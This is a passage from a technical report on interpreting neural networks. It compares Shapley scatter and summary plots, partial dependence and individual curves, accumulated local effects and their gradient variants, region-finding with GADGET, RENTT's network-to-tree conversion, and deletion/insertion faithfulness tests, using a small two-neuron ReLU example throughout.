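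Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. Plotted against the feature's value, the Shapley values therefore form a straight line that has the coefficient as its slope and crosses zero at the average. If a feature has a curved effect but no interactions, the points form a single curve. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) points out that this curve can be read as the effect of changing that feature alone.

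Vertical spread means that cases with the same value of a feature get different contributions. With exact marginal Shapley values, the cause is an interaction. In the two-neuron example, the marginal contribution of x1 works out as

(f(x1, x2) − x2 + 0.5)/2

At x1 = 0.1, the contribution of x1 ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 depending on x2. The range shrinks to zero at x1 = 0.5 and widens again to the right, so the points form a bow tie. Colouring the points by x2 shows the interaction, since those with low x2 slope down from left to right and those with high x2 slope up.

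Inputs can interact even at a value where the contributions have a narrow spread. At x1 = 0.5, every contribution is zero, yet the coefficient of x1 is −1 for low x2 and 1 for high x2. The interaction is visible from how the two colours cross.

With many features, the best one to colour by may not be obvious, and correlated features can produce similar patterns. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) therefore recommends confirming the cause with *SHAP interaction values*, which split each contribution into a main effect and an interaction with each other feature. In a model of mortality, the contributions of systolic blood pressure were widely spread, mostly because of an interaction with age. In the two-neuron example, the main effect of x1 is zero everywhere, and the whole bow tie is x1's half of the interaction with x2.

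Spread can have other causes, including sampling error when the software estimates the Shapley values. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which models the background signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, treats large scatter as a sign that the model has not determined a feature's effect well, and finds it most often at the extremes of a feature's range. Sparse data is a plausible explanation, but the bow tie is also widest at its ends even though its function is known exactly. Colours and more samples are therefore worth trying before attributing the scatter to the data.

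### Why the slope is not the coefficient

When features interact, the slope in a scatter plot mixes the coefficient at an input with coefficients elsewhere. With two independent features, the slope of x2's marginal contribution is halfway between the coefficient of x2 at the input and the average of that coefficient over all values of x1. In the left region of the two-neuron example, the coefficient is 0 but its average is 1, so the contribution of x2 rises with a slope of 0.5. The output stays at zero, so the contribution of x1 falls by the same amount.

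*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) found a similar problem on a standard test function. The scatter plot showed that two features interact, but it did not make clear that their effects are nearly flat when both are small, which was clear from curves of the model's output for individual cases.

Shapley values can even curve where the network is made of straight pieces. Filom and colleagues demonstrated this with max(0, x1 − x2), which is the second unit of the two-neuron example. For features spread evenly and independently over 0 to 1, their formula for the marginal contribution of x1 becomes

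x1²/4 − (1 − x2)²/4 + max(0, x1 − x2)/2 − 1/12

The squared terms come from averaging over the data. As x1 rises, it crosses the unit's boundary for more and more values of x2, so the average slope increases gradually. If x2 is 0.9 and x1 rises from 0 to 0.8, the unit stays off and the output stays at zero, but the contribution of x1 rises along a curve from −0.086 to 0.074. In the full two-neuron example, the first unit adds an equal and opposite curve, so the contributions are piecewise linear. This cancellation depends on the features being evenly spread.

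A smooth curve in the scatter plot is therefore not evidence that the network is smooth, and a bend may not mark the edge of a region. Software usually averages over a finite sample of cases, which replaces the curve with many short straight pieces. For this unit, the contribution of x1 can bend at the x2 value of every case in the sample, so changing the sample moves the bends. Shapley values measured from one fixed reference remain piecewise linear because they only combine the network's outputs at a few inputs. Integrated gradients can curve even with a fixed reference, because the share of the line in each region changes as the input moves. Plotting the coefficients shows where the network's slopes change.

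Filom and colleagues trace the curvature to the slanted boundaries between regions. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so its regions are rectangular, and its marginal Shapley values are constant within each cell of a grid.

### The summary plot

A *summary plot* gives each feature one row. As *Analyzing Impact of Socio-Economic Factors on COVID-19 Mortality Prediction Using SHAP Value* (2023) describes, each point is one case, its horizontal position shows the feature's contribution, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Overlapping points spread out vertically, so the row is thicker where many cases have similar contributions. Rows are usually ordered by average absolute contribution.

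For the two-neuron example with marginal Shapley values, x2 comes first, with an average contribution size of 0.25 compared with 0.083 for x1. Its row runs from −0.75 to 0.75, with mostly blue points on the left and red on the right, so higher values of x2 tend to go with higher contributions. The row for x1 runs from −0.25 to 0.25 and has both red and blue points at each end. A U-shaped effect would instead put the red and blue points together on the right and the middle values on the left. Mixed colours at both ends suggest an interaction, but identifying the other feature involved requires the scatter plot.

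### Five choices and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey organise contribution methods by five mathematical choices. Not every method involves all five, but each depends on at least one.

| Choice | What it decides | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the output is when a feature is absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the prediction is compared with | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
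| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the layers | LRP, DeepLIFT |

They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share these choices. The second and third rows of the earlier table, for example, use the same network, input and reference, and differ only because Shapley values take a different route. Sarpong and Commey also propose that studies report ten things:

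1. The model and the output explained, such as a class score or a probability.
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing for display, such as taking absolute values.
3. The reference or set of references.
4. How the method fills in absent features or alters the input.
5. The path or sampling scheme.
6. Which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies.
7. The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the likely error.
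8. Whether the contributions change when the network's weights or the training labels are randomised.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. Known weaknesses that apply to this use.

They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and fill it in for two illustrative cases. The first uses TreeSHAP to explain a credit-risk model with 14 features, with 1,000 reference cases. Under known weaknesses, they list the correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. The second applies integrated gradients to an image classifier, with a blurred copy of the image as the reference and 200 steps along the line.

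All ten items are too much for a caption, but readers can't interpret a scatter or summary plot without the first five. For the bow tie, this caption would be enough: "Exact marginal Shapley values for the output f, with absent features averaged over the unit square and no processing for display."

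## Effect curves averaged over the data

An effect curve averages all the cases into a single line, so it is easier to read than a scatter plot of contributions. However, opposite effects can cancel in the average, and the two standard ways of averaging can give different curves when features are correlated.

### Partial dependence

The income curve in the credit-score example was a *partial dependence* curve, the most widely used kind, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. As a formula, its height at a value v is

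PD(v) = (1/n) × sum over all n cases of f(v, the case's other features)

Drawing the curve at K values takes K × n runs of the network.

In the two-neuron example, both units average x1²/2 over all values of x2. The output is the first unit minus the second, so the curve for x1 is flat at zero, even though the coefficient of x1 is −1, 0 or 1 depending on the region. At every value of x1, slopes of 1 and −1 are equally common, so they cancel. The curve for x2 is the straight line x2 − 0.5, which has a slope of 1 even though the coefficient of x2 ranges from 0 to 2.

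### The individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It shows how the prediction for that case would change if only the chosen feature varied. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve.

In the two-neuron example, the individual curve for x1 in a case with x2 = 0.8 stays at zero until x1 = 0.2, rises to 0.6 at x1 = 0.8, and then stays flat. For a case with x2 = 0.2, the curve falls by 0.6 over the same range. In general, the total change from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1 is 2 × x2 − 1.

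Splitting the data at x2 = 0.5 and averaging each half makes the effect visible. The average curve for the upper half is S-shaped and rises by 0.5, while the curve for the lower half falls by 0.5.

Individual curves often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also draw *centred* curves, which all start from zero, and *derivative* curves, which show the slope of each curve. If a feature has no interactions, its centred curves coincide, and so do its derivative curves. For a ReLU network, a derivative curve is a series of flat steps whose heights are the feature's coefficients in the regions the case would pass through. When x2 = 0.8, the derivative curve for x1 has steps at heights 0, 1 and 0.

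In one example from Goldstein and colleagues, a small neural network predicts tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. On average, the predicted score rises with pH, but for many low-alcohol wines it falls at first and rises only at high pH. Each wine's actual pH is marked on its curve, and the rising parts of the curves for these low-alcohol wines have no marks. So the network was extrapolating there, probably from the trend for stronger wines.

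Individual curves also show interactions that a network learned from noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues fit a model without the interaction, use it to simulate 19 new data sets, train a new network on each, and plot its curves. They then hide the original plot among the 19 simulated ones. If the interaction isn't real, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the original. For the wine network, the original plot was easy to confuse with one of the simulated ones, so the evidence for an interaction with pH was modest.

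For a model of a depression trial, the real plot stood out clearly. The average curve showed no difference between cognitive therapy and an antidepressant, but the predicted difference for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points on a standard depression scale, a clinically significant range.

Plots of individual curves become crowded with more than a few hundred cases, as *VINE* (2019) also notes. Plotting only a random sample of the curves helps, as does colouring them by a second feature.

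### Combinations that do not occur

Partial dependence combines every value of a feature with every case. To draw a curve for temperature in the bicycle-rental example, we would have to set the temperature of every January hour to 30 °C. The training data contain no such hour, so nothing in the network's training determines what it predicts for one. Curves for individual cases have the same problem.

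Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested partial dependence curves on networks trained with two nearly equal features. He generated 200 cases with an output of x1 + x2² plus noise, trained a network with ten hidden units, and repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in cross-validation, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to show the straight-line effect of x1 or the curved effect of x2. Partial dependence requires predictions for unrealistic combinations of the two features, and good accuracy on realistic inputs does not make those predictions reliable.

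An alternative is to average the predictions only over cases whose real value is close to v. This *marginal* curve avoids unrealistic inputs, but it mixes the effect of a feature with the effects of everything correlated with it. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) illustrates the difference with a function that amounts to a single ReLU unit, max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), on data where x2 always equals x1. On this data, the unit is on when x1 is below 0.5, with a slope of −1 for x1, and off above 0.5.

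- The marginal curve falls with a slope of −2 up to 0.5, because x2 rises along with x1.
- The partial dependence curve is (1 − x1)²/2. It continues to fall after 0.5, where no real case responds to x1.
- A curve that adds up the slopes of real cases falls with a slope of −1 up to 0.5 and is flat after that.

### Accumulated local effects

The third curve is an example of *accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley introduced in 2016 and published in a journal with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. The definition is

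ALE(v) = ∫ (average slope of f with respect to the feature, among cases where the feature equals z) dz − constant

with the integral running from the feature's lowest value up to v. Because it averages slopes instead of predictions, differences in the level of the output caused by other features drop out. Because it uses only the cases found at each value, it needs no unrealistic combinations. The constant makes the average height of the curve over the data zero.

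Few cases have exactly the same value of a feature, so in practice we use bins:

1. Divide the range of the feature into K bins, usually with equal numbers of cases. Let z_(k−1) and z_k be the edges of bin k, and n_k the number of cases in it.
2. For each case in bin k, run the network with the feature at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, leaving the other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences, which gives the rise of the curve across the bin: (1/n_k) × sum over cases in bin k of [f(z_k, other features) − f(z_(k−1), other features)].
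4. Add up the rises from the first bin to the current one, then subtract the average height over the data.

Suppose a bin in the two-neuron example runs from x1 = 0.4 to 0.6 and contains three cases, with x2 values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Moving x1 across the bin changes the output by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, so the curve rises by their average, about 0.07. With many cases, the positive and negative changes cancel, and the accumulated effects curve for x1 is flat, like the partial dependence curve.

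In Apley's experiment with nearly equal features, the ALE curves were close to the true effects in all 50 repetitions. ALE also takes less computation, since it runs the model twice for each case, while partial dependence runs it K times. On census data for 30,162 people, each ALE curve took about 9 seconds and each partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical curves on these data, so correlation between features does not always distort partial dependence.

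### What the accumulated curve gives up

ALE curves can be misleading when features both interact and are correlated. If x2 in the two-neuron example equals x1 plus or minus a small random amount, all the cases lie close to the line x1 = x2, half on each side. The table shows the slope of each curve on the two halves of the range.

| Curve | Slope below 0.5 | Slope above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, x1 | 0 | 0 |
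| Partial dependence, x2 | 1 | 1 |
| ALE, x1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ALE, x2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Network's output as both features rise together | 0 | 2 |

The ALE curve has slope 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, which matches how the network behaves along the data. The partial dependence curve has slope 1 throughout, which is wrong in both halves.

But the ALE curve for x1 is V-shaped, and no individual curve has this shape. As x1 rises, the prediction for any one case never falls if x2 is above 0.5 and never rises if x2 is below 0.5. The V appears because the cases at the left of the plot have low x2 and those at the right have high x2. An ALE curve describes the effects of small changes to the cases found at each value of a feature, so it does not show how a large change would affect any one case.

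Apley discusses a similar example, the product of two correlated, normally distributed features. The partial dependence curve is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is a parabola. He thinks the choice between them matters little in practice, because neither curve means much on its own when the interaction is so strong.

ALE also has a version for pairs of features, usually drawn as a heatmap. It shows only the interaction, after subtracting the separate curve for each feature. In the census model, the heatmap value for 75-year-olds falls by 0.5 as their working week goes from 35 to 80 hours. Their predicted chance of a high income still rises over that range, by about 0.6 on the log-odds scale, once the separate curve for hours is added back.

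### Gradient versions for neural networks

The standard estimate moves each case to both edges of its bin, which can also create unrealistic inputs if the bins are wide. It needs separate runs for every feature, or 2 × n × d runs for n cases and d features.

*DALE* (differential accumulated local effects) instead uses the gradient at each real case:

rise across bin k = width of the bin × average slope of the cases in it

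Backpropagation returns the slopes for all features at once, so n gradients are enough for all the curves. For a ReLU network, the data used for a coefficient plot is therefore also enough to draw the ALE curves. Changing the number of bins only regroups the slopes we already have.

Gkolemis and colleagues timed both methods on a network with six hidden layers of 1,024 units, using 100,000 cases. With 100 features, the standard method took 15 minutes and DALE took a few seconds. DALE has no advantage for a single feature. On a network trained on bicycle-rental data, one curve took 0.85 seconds with the standard method and 1.17 seconds with DALE, while 11 curves took 10.9 seconds with the standard method and 1.39 seconds with DALE.

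They also compared the accuracy of the hour-of-day curves as the bins widened. The table gives the mean squared error as a share of the curve's own variance, measured against a curve with 200 bins.

| Number of bins | Standard estimate | DALE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The DALE paper attributes the standard method's errors to unrealistic inputs at the edges of the bins. DALE also makes errors when the bins are wide, because it draws a straight line across each bin even if the slope changes inside it.

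*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) makes two additions. The first is the standard deviation of the slopes in each bin, which reveals when positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. For x1 in the two-neuron example, the average slope is zero everywhere, but the standard deviation rises from 0 at x1 = 0 to 1 at x1 = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x1 = 1. A plot with this band around the curve would show that x1 has an effect.

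RHALE's second addition is to choose the bins automatically. Narrow bins contain few cases, so their averages are noisy, while wide bins can hide changes in the average slope. Those changes also inflate the standard deviation, which makes a curved effect look like an interaction. RHALE searches for the set of bins that minimises the spread of slopes within bins, subject to a minimum number of cases in each and with a slight preference for wide bins. It therefore uses one wide bin where the slope is constant and several narrow bins where the slope changes.

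On a simulated function with five straight pieces of different lengths, RHALE was more accurate than equal-width bins, however many bins were used. For a network trained on California house prices, RHALE's estimates from 1,000 cases were about as accurate as those from the best number of equal-width bins, and no one had to search for that number. Predicted prices fell with latitude and rose with median income for almost all cases, although the slopes varied widely.

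Gradients can miss abrupt changes. In one of the RHALE paper's examples, the output is 0.2 × X1 − 5 × X2, plus 10 × X2 whenever X3 is above zero. The slope for X3 is zero everywhere except at the jump, so RHALE shows no effect and no spread, and Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that X3 is unrelated to the output. But moving X3 from just below zero to just above it changes the output by 10 × X2. Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted trees to data from the same formula and found this interaction from the derivative curves, concentrated where X3 is between −0.025 and 0.025. A ReLU network has no jumps, but it can have a ramp so steep and narrow that no training case lies on it. Comparing DALE with the standard estimate is a way to check for this with little compute.

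### Finding regions where the curves agree

The split at x2 = 0.5 was easy to find because the two-neuron example has only one other feature. With dozens of features, we need an algorithm to find useful splits. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced one called GADGET. The user chooses which features to draw curves for and which features the algorithm may split on. GADGET then works like a decision tree:

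1. For every candidate split, divide the cases into two groups.
2. In each group, shift every individual curve so that its average height is zero. Add up the squared distances between these curves and the group's average curve, over all the chosen features.
3. Keep the split with the smallest total, and repeat the process inside each group.

Shifting the curves removes differences in level, so the remaining distances come only from interactions. If GADGET can split on every feature involved in the interactions, enough splits will reduce the total distance to zero. That could take many regions, so users normally stop after a few.

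In the two-neuron example, the best split on x2 for the x1 curves is at 0.5. It lowers the typical distance between an individual curve and its average from 0.20 to 0.09, which removes 80% of the variance. The rest remains because the total change in the output still ranges from 0 to 1 within the upper half.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a network with ten hidden units, trained on 500 simulated cases. The slope for the first feature was 3 when the third feature was positive and −3 when it was not. The partial dependence curve for the first feature was almost flat. GADGET split the data once, at about zero on the third feature, and the individual curves within each group then almost coincided.

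GADGET can also use ALE slopes or Shapley values instead of individual curves. This matters when features are correlated, because individual curves then include unrealistic inputs, and a split might separate differences that never occur in real cases. Another approach is to cluster the individual curves by shape and then look for features that describe the clusters, but Herbinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which this produced misleading interpretations.

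Before searching for splits, we can check whether a feature has any interactions. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures how much of the prediction's variance is left after subtracting two partial dependence functions, one for the feature and one for all the other features together. For x1 in the two-neuron example, the squared H-statistic is one third. There is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction, and the statistic has the same problems with correlated features as partial dependence.

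The Python package Effector, which produced the regional curves for bicycle rentals in the first section, implements these methods. Users can change the algorithm that finds regions, the binning method and the measure of spread. In a comparison that Gkolemis and colleagues last checked in July 2026, no other package offered the full range of global methods, and hardly any supported regional ones. The original GADGET code, for instance, was available only as a reference implementation in R.

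### Errors in the estimated curves

An effect curve is an estimate from a limited number of cases, so it can rise or fall by chance. In the two-neuron example, the true curves for x1 are flat. With 100 random cases, the estimated change from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1 has a standard error of about 0.06 for partial dependence and 0.07 for DALE, so a small slope in either curve could easily be due to chance.

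Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measure the error of an estimated effect curve against the curve of the true relationship in the data, and split that error into four parts. Two parts come from the model, which may be systematically wrong or may vary with the training sample. The other two come from estimating the curve. A reader who only wants to know what a given network computes can ignore the first two.

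For partial dependence, the variance due to estimation is the variance of the individual curves at that point divided by n. Once the curves are centred, it is zero for a feature without interactions, since the curves are then identical. ALE's estimation variance also depends on interactions, but each bin uses only its own cases. With K equally full bins, the variance is

(K/n) × sum over bins of the variance of the differences within each bin

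Using more bins increases K/n, but it also makes the differences smaller if the model is smooth. These effects roughly cancel for a ReLU network once the bins are narrow, but not for a decision tree, because a jump is just as large in a narrow bin as in a wide one. ALE also has a bias from the width of the bins, and another if some bins are empty.

Heiß and colleagues measured these errors in simulations with boosted trees and generalized additive models, which are sums of smooth curves. They compared effect curves estimated from the training data with curves estimated from held-out data. Any bias from using the training data was negligible, and its larger number of cases mattered more, although held-out data is cleaner in theory because the model has not been fitted to it.

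The difference was greatest for ALE. In one setting with 1,250 cases, the researchers deliberately overfitted boosted trees and compared curves drawn from all the cases with those from a held-out fifth. For one feature, the variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 with all the cases and 0.60 with the held-out ones, while the variance of the partial dependence curve was 0.23 and 0.24. The held-out set had only 250 cases for about 100 bins, so most bins contained two or three cases.

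Cross-validation trains five models and averages the curves from their held-out cases. It often gave the lowest variance, especially for overfitted models, but the average curve describes the five models rather than the one in use.

The same setting shows how correlation affects partial dependence. Two features had a correlation of 0.9, and the boosted trees were now well tuned. For the first feature, partial dependence had a mean squared error of 0.28 and ALE had one of 0.016, each measured against its own true curve. Most of the partial dependence error was bias, so averaging over more cases would not have removed it.

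These experiments used at most seven features and no neural networks. The formulas apply to any model, but the advice to use training data has not been tested directly on deep networks.

### Graph networks and other recent uses

ALE is now a routine way to present models of tabular data. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses it with 20 bins to plot effects on the log relative hazard in a survival model. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses it to rank features, because older importance measures often give drastically different results when features are correlated.

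Graph neural networks make predictions about items, called nodes, and the links between them. Each node's prediction depends on its neighbours' features as well as its own. The standard accumulated local effects (ALE) estimate changes many cases at once, which is harmless when the cases are separate rows of a table, but in a graph, changing one node can alter the predictions for other changed nodes nearby.

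Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, compared this quick method with an exact one that changes one node at a time. They trained two types of network to predict links in two real graphs. One contained citations between 159,734 papers on artificial intelligence. The other was a map of the blood vessels in a mouse brain and had about 1.7 million nodes.

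On simulated graphs, the quick method's error grew with the number of nodes it changed at once, while the exact method's did not. On the real graphs, the methods differed significantly for one of the four networks under one statistical test and for none under a second. Kaczyńska and colleagues point out that the lack of a significant difference does not prove the curves are the same. They suggest averaging several quick curves when the exact method would take too long, because the quick curves varied more from run to run.

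For the citation graph, both types of network predicted more links for papers with a larger share of authors from big technology companies. For the blood vessels, the predicted chance of a link rose with a node's height in one network and fell in the other, although the two were almost equally accurate (AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89). At least one of these curves must be wrong about the brain, even if both describe their networks accurately.

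## Testing whether a picture matches the network

The two networks trained on mouse brain data were almost equally accurate but had opposite effect curves, so we can't use accuracy to judge whether a picture of a network is faithful. We have to test the picture against the network. The usual tests check whether the picture reproduces the network's output, gives the right answer on problems where the answer is known, or identifies the features whose removal matters most. Other tests check whether the picture changes when the network's weights change.

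### Reproducing the output

If a picture comes with a formula, we can check that the formula gives the network's prediction. This catches errors in the calculation, but a match at a single input is only weak evidence that the slopes are right. At (0.9, 0.6), the two-neuron example outputs 0.2. The correct formula, 2 × x2 − 1, gives 0.2, but so does x1 − 0.7, which has different slopes.

Testing the two formulas at other inputs in the same region distinguishes them. At (0.9, 0.7), the network outputs 0.4, the first formula gives 0.4 and the second still gives 0.2. With d features, a linear formula that matches the network at d + 1 inputs in one region matches it throughout that region, provided the inputs don't all lie on one hyperplane (a line when d = 2).

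Contributions are harder to check this way, because they can add up perfectly and still divide the credit badly.

### Turning a network into a tree

Monke and colleagues test other methods against an exact reproduction of the network. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), rewrites a network as a decision tree. Each level of the tree corresponds to one hidden unit, and each branch point tests whether that unit is on, which depends on a weighted sum of the features. Each leaf holds the linear formula for one activation pattern. In the two-neuron example, the first level tests whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1, the second tests whether x1 exceeds x2, and the four leaves hold the formulas for the four regions.

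A complete tree doubles in size with every additional ReLU unit, so RENTT builds only the branches that the data reach. The conversion from network to tree is exact for piecewise linear activation functions and approximate for smooth ones, and a final sigmoid or softmax stays outside the tree. Monke and colleagues also derive the conversion for convolutional and recurrent networks, but their software handles only fully connected ones.

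On three classification data sets, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while that of an earlier algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues grew as the 19th power. For memory, the powers were 1.7 to 1.9 for RENTT and about 8.7 for the earlier algorithm. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units gives an estimate of 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for RENTT.

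The trees matched the networks' error or accuracy on every data set. Networks with 12 hidden units became trees of 39 to 398 nodes. A network with 96 hidden units, which predicts forest type in the Rocky Mountains, became a tree of 7.6 million nodes. That is too many to read, so Monke and colleagues summarise each tree with two numbers per feature, its coefficient and its contribution, which they define as gradient times input. Software can compute both for any single case without building a tree.

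The global ranking comes from averaging the absolute contributions within each region and then averaging over the regions, so a region with one case has as much influence as one with thousands.

### RENTT against five other methods

Monke and colleagues compared these numbers with three local methods, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, and two global ones, Shapley Effects and SAGE. BreakDown resembles SHAP but adds the features in a single order. In the two-neuron example at (0.9, 0.6), fixing x1 first leaves the average output at 0, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 0.2. Fixing x2 first gives each input 0.1. The Shapley values, 0.05 and 0.15, are the averages over the two orders. Shapley Effects divide the output's variance among the features, and SAGE does the same with the model's predictive power.

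In the first comparison, Monke and colleagues ran each method on both a network and its tree. The two models make the same predictions on the data, so a method should explain them in the same way. They measured how far the explanations differed by the relative error, the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of contributions divided by their average size. BreakDown's error was usually below 5% on regression tasks but between 225% and 278% on the iris, wine and car data. LIME and SHAP also had large errors on most of the classification tasks.

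Monke and colleagues conclude that these methods depend on how a model is implemented. However, all three methods use only a model's outputs, so they cannot detect its internal structure. Pruning is a simpler explanation. The pruned tree lacks branches for activation patterns that never occur in the data, but the three methods query the model with artificial mixtures of features that may need those branches. The tree and the network may therefore give different outputs for these inputs.

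The second comparison used functions with known slopes. On |x|, RENTT returned the correct slopes of −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown differed from RENTT's contributions only by a constant offset of 0.5, while LIME produced plateaus. On 4 × x1 + x2 + 0.001 × x3, SHAP and BreakDown again differed from RENTT mainly by an offset.

The gaps were much larger on the remaining data sets. Across all regression tasks, the relative error between RENTT and each local method ranged from 153% to 549%. On classification tasks it ranged from 1,696% to 10,379%, while LIME, SHAP and BreakDown differed from each other by 44% to 496%.

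For the global methods, Monke and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to compare the order of the features. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no systematic agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Data set | Shapley Effects and SAGE | Shapley Effects and RENTT | SAGE and RENTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
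| California house prices | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Iris flowers | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Car ratings | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forest cover | 0.97 | −0.41 | −0.44 |

### Is RENTT the ground truth?

Monke and colleagues call RENTT's numbers "ground truth" and conclude that the other methods fail to reproduce them. The term is fair for the coefficients, because a ReLU network has only one set of slopes at an input inside a region. But contributions can be defined in more than one way, and calling RENTT's version ground truth counts other methods as wrong for using a different definition.

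In the two-neuron example at (0.9, 0.6), RENTT's contributions are 0 and 1.2, while the marginal Shapley values are 0.05 and 0.15. Both sets are exact, yet the relative error between them is about 210%. RENTT measures from zero and leaves an intercept of −1, while the Shapley values measure from the average output. Monke and colleagues acknowledge the different intercepts but leave them uncorrected because they regard the intercept as part of each method.

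On classification tasks, the scales also differ because RENTT's contributions describe the class score before the final softmax, while the other methods normally explain the probability. In the car data, RENTT gives the purchase price an average contribution of 6.43, which is too large to be a share of a probability.

The definitions of the global methods differ even more clearly from RENTT's. On the linear function, Shapley Effects assigned 0.057 to x1 and 0.0034 to x2, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Monke and colleagues say this misrepresents the coefficients, whose ratio is 4 to 1. But Shapley Effects measure contributions to variance, which depend on the square of a coefficient, so the expected ratio is 16 to 1 if the features are equally spread. The features averaged about 0.1 in this test. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, the two terms would have variances of 0.053 and 0.0033, close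 to the reported values.

On the California data, RENTT ranks longitude first while Shapley Effects put it close to zero, so a reader who takes either ranking simply as "importance" will misunderstand the other. The comparison is good evidence that the methods are not interchangeable, but weak evidence that the methods other than RENTT are wrong.

### A genetics problem with known answers

Testing on a problem with a known formula is fairer if the test compares the same quantity in the network and the formula. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) does this for slopes. Its data describe 10,000 simulated individuals with 64 genetic positions (loci), each with two variants coded as −1 and 1. Each locus has its own effect and interacts with at most one other, which gives 32 interacting pairs. Across the five traits, the separate effects account for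 12% to 100% of the genetic variance.

If locus i interacts with locus j, the slope of the trait with respect to locus i is

slope = b_i + b_ij × x_j

where b_i is the effect of locus i and b_ij is the strength of the interaction. Suppose b_i is 2 and b_ij is 0.5. The slope is then 2.5 in individuals with x_j = 1 and 1.5 in those with x_j = −1. Both variants are equally common, so the average slope is 2, the locus's own effect. Half the difference between the two groups is 0.5, the interaction.

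The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 leaky ReLU units and no constant (bias) terms. Omitting these terms hardly affected its accuracy. Without them, the intercept that complicates the RENTT comparison is zero in every region, so the slopes times the inputs add up exactly to the output.

In *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, Golden, Sandler and York (2025) report that the slopes averaged over the test individuals accurately recovered the separate effects, and that averages over the combinations of variants at two loci recovered the interactions. This worked for traits with different mixtures of effects and at several levels of added noise.

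The result is informative because the data did not guarantee it. No individual has a value between −1 and 1, so a network could predict every trait correctly and still have the wrong slope at both values. Averaging over many individuals evidently removed most of these errors.

The main data set was an easy case. It had no noise, both variants were equally common at every locus, and the loci were independent of each other. In real genomes, neighbouring loci are often correlated, and a network can spread an effect over several of them. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the slopes could be a poor description of the network or the network could have learned the wrong formula.

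### Removing features and watching the output

Nobody knows the correct contributions for photographs, so researchers often test a heatmap by removing pixels. A *deletion* test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the heatmap found the pixels the network relies on, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An *insertion* test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

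Both tests replace missing pixels with some value, and the choice of value can decide the result. At (0.2, 0.9), the two-neuron example outputs 0.1. If we replace missing features with 0, removing x2 changes the output by 0.3 and removing x1 changes it by 0.1. If we replace them with 0.5, the two numbers swap.

The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data. A fall in probability might mean that the alteration removed useful evidence, or only that the network responds unpredictably to an image of a dog covered in grey squares.

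In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel tested nine methods in October 2026 on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They replaced missing pixels with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion, then subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area. The table shows the three methods closest to those in this report. Grad-SHAP is a sampled version of expected gradients.

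| Network | Plain gradient | Grad-SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.396 | 0.389 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.158 | 0.311 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.296 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.325 | 0.362 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.294 | 0.343 | 0.374 |

Integrated gradients had the best score of the three on every network, but beat the plain gradient by only 0.001 on ResNet50. Other rankings depended heavily on the network. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect, had the best score of all on VGG16, at 0.532, but did worse than integrated gradients on ConvNeXt and ViT.

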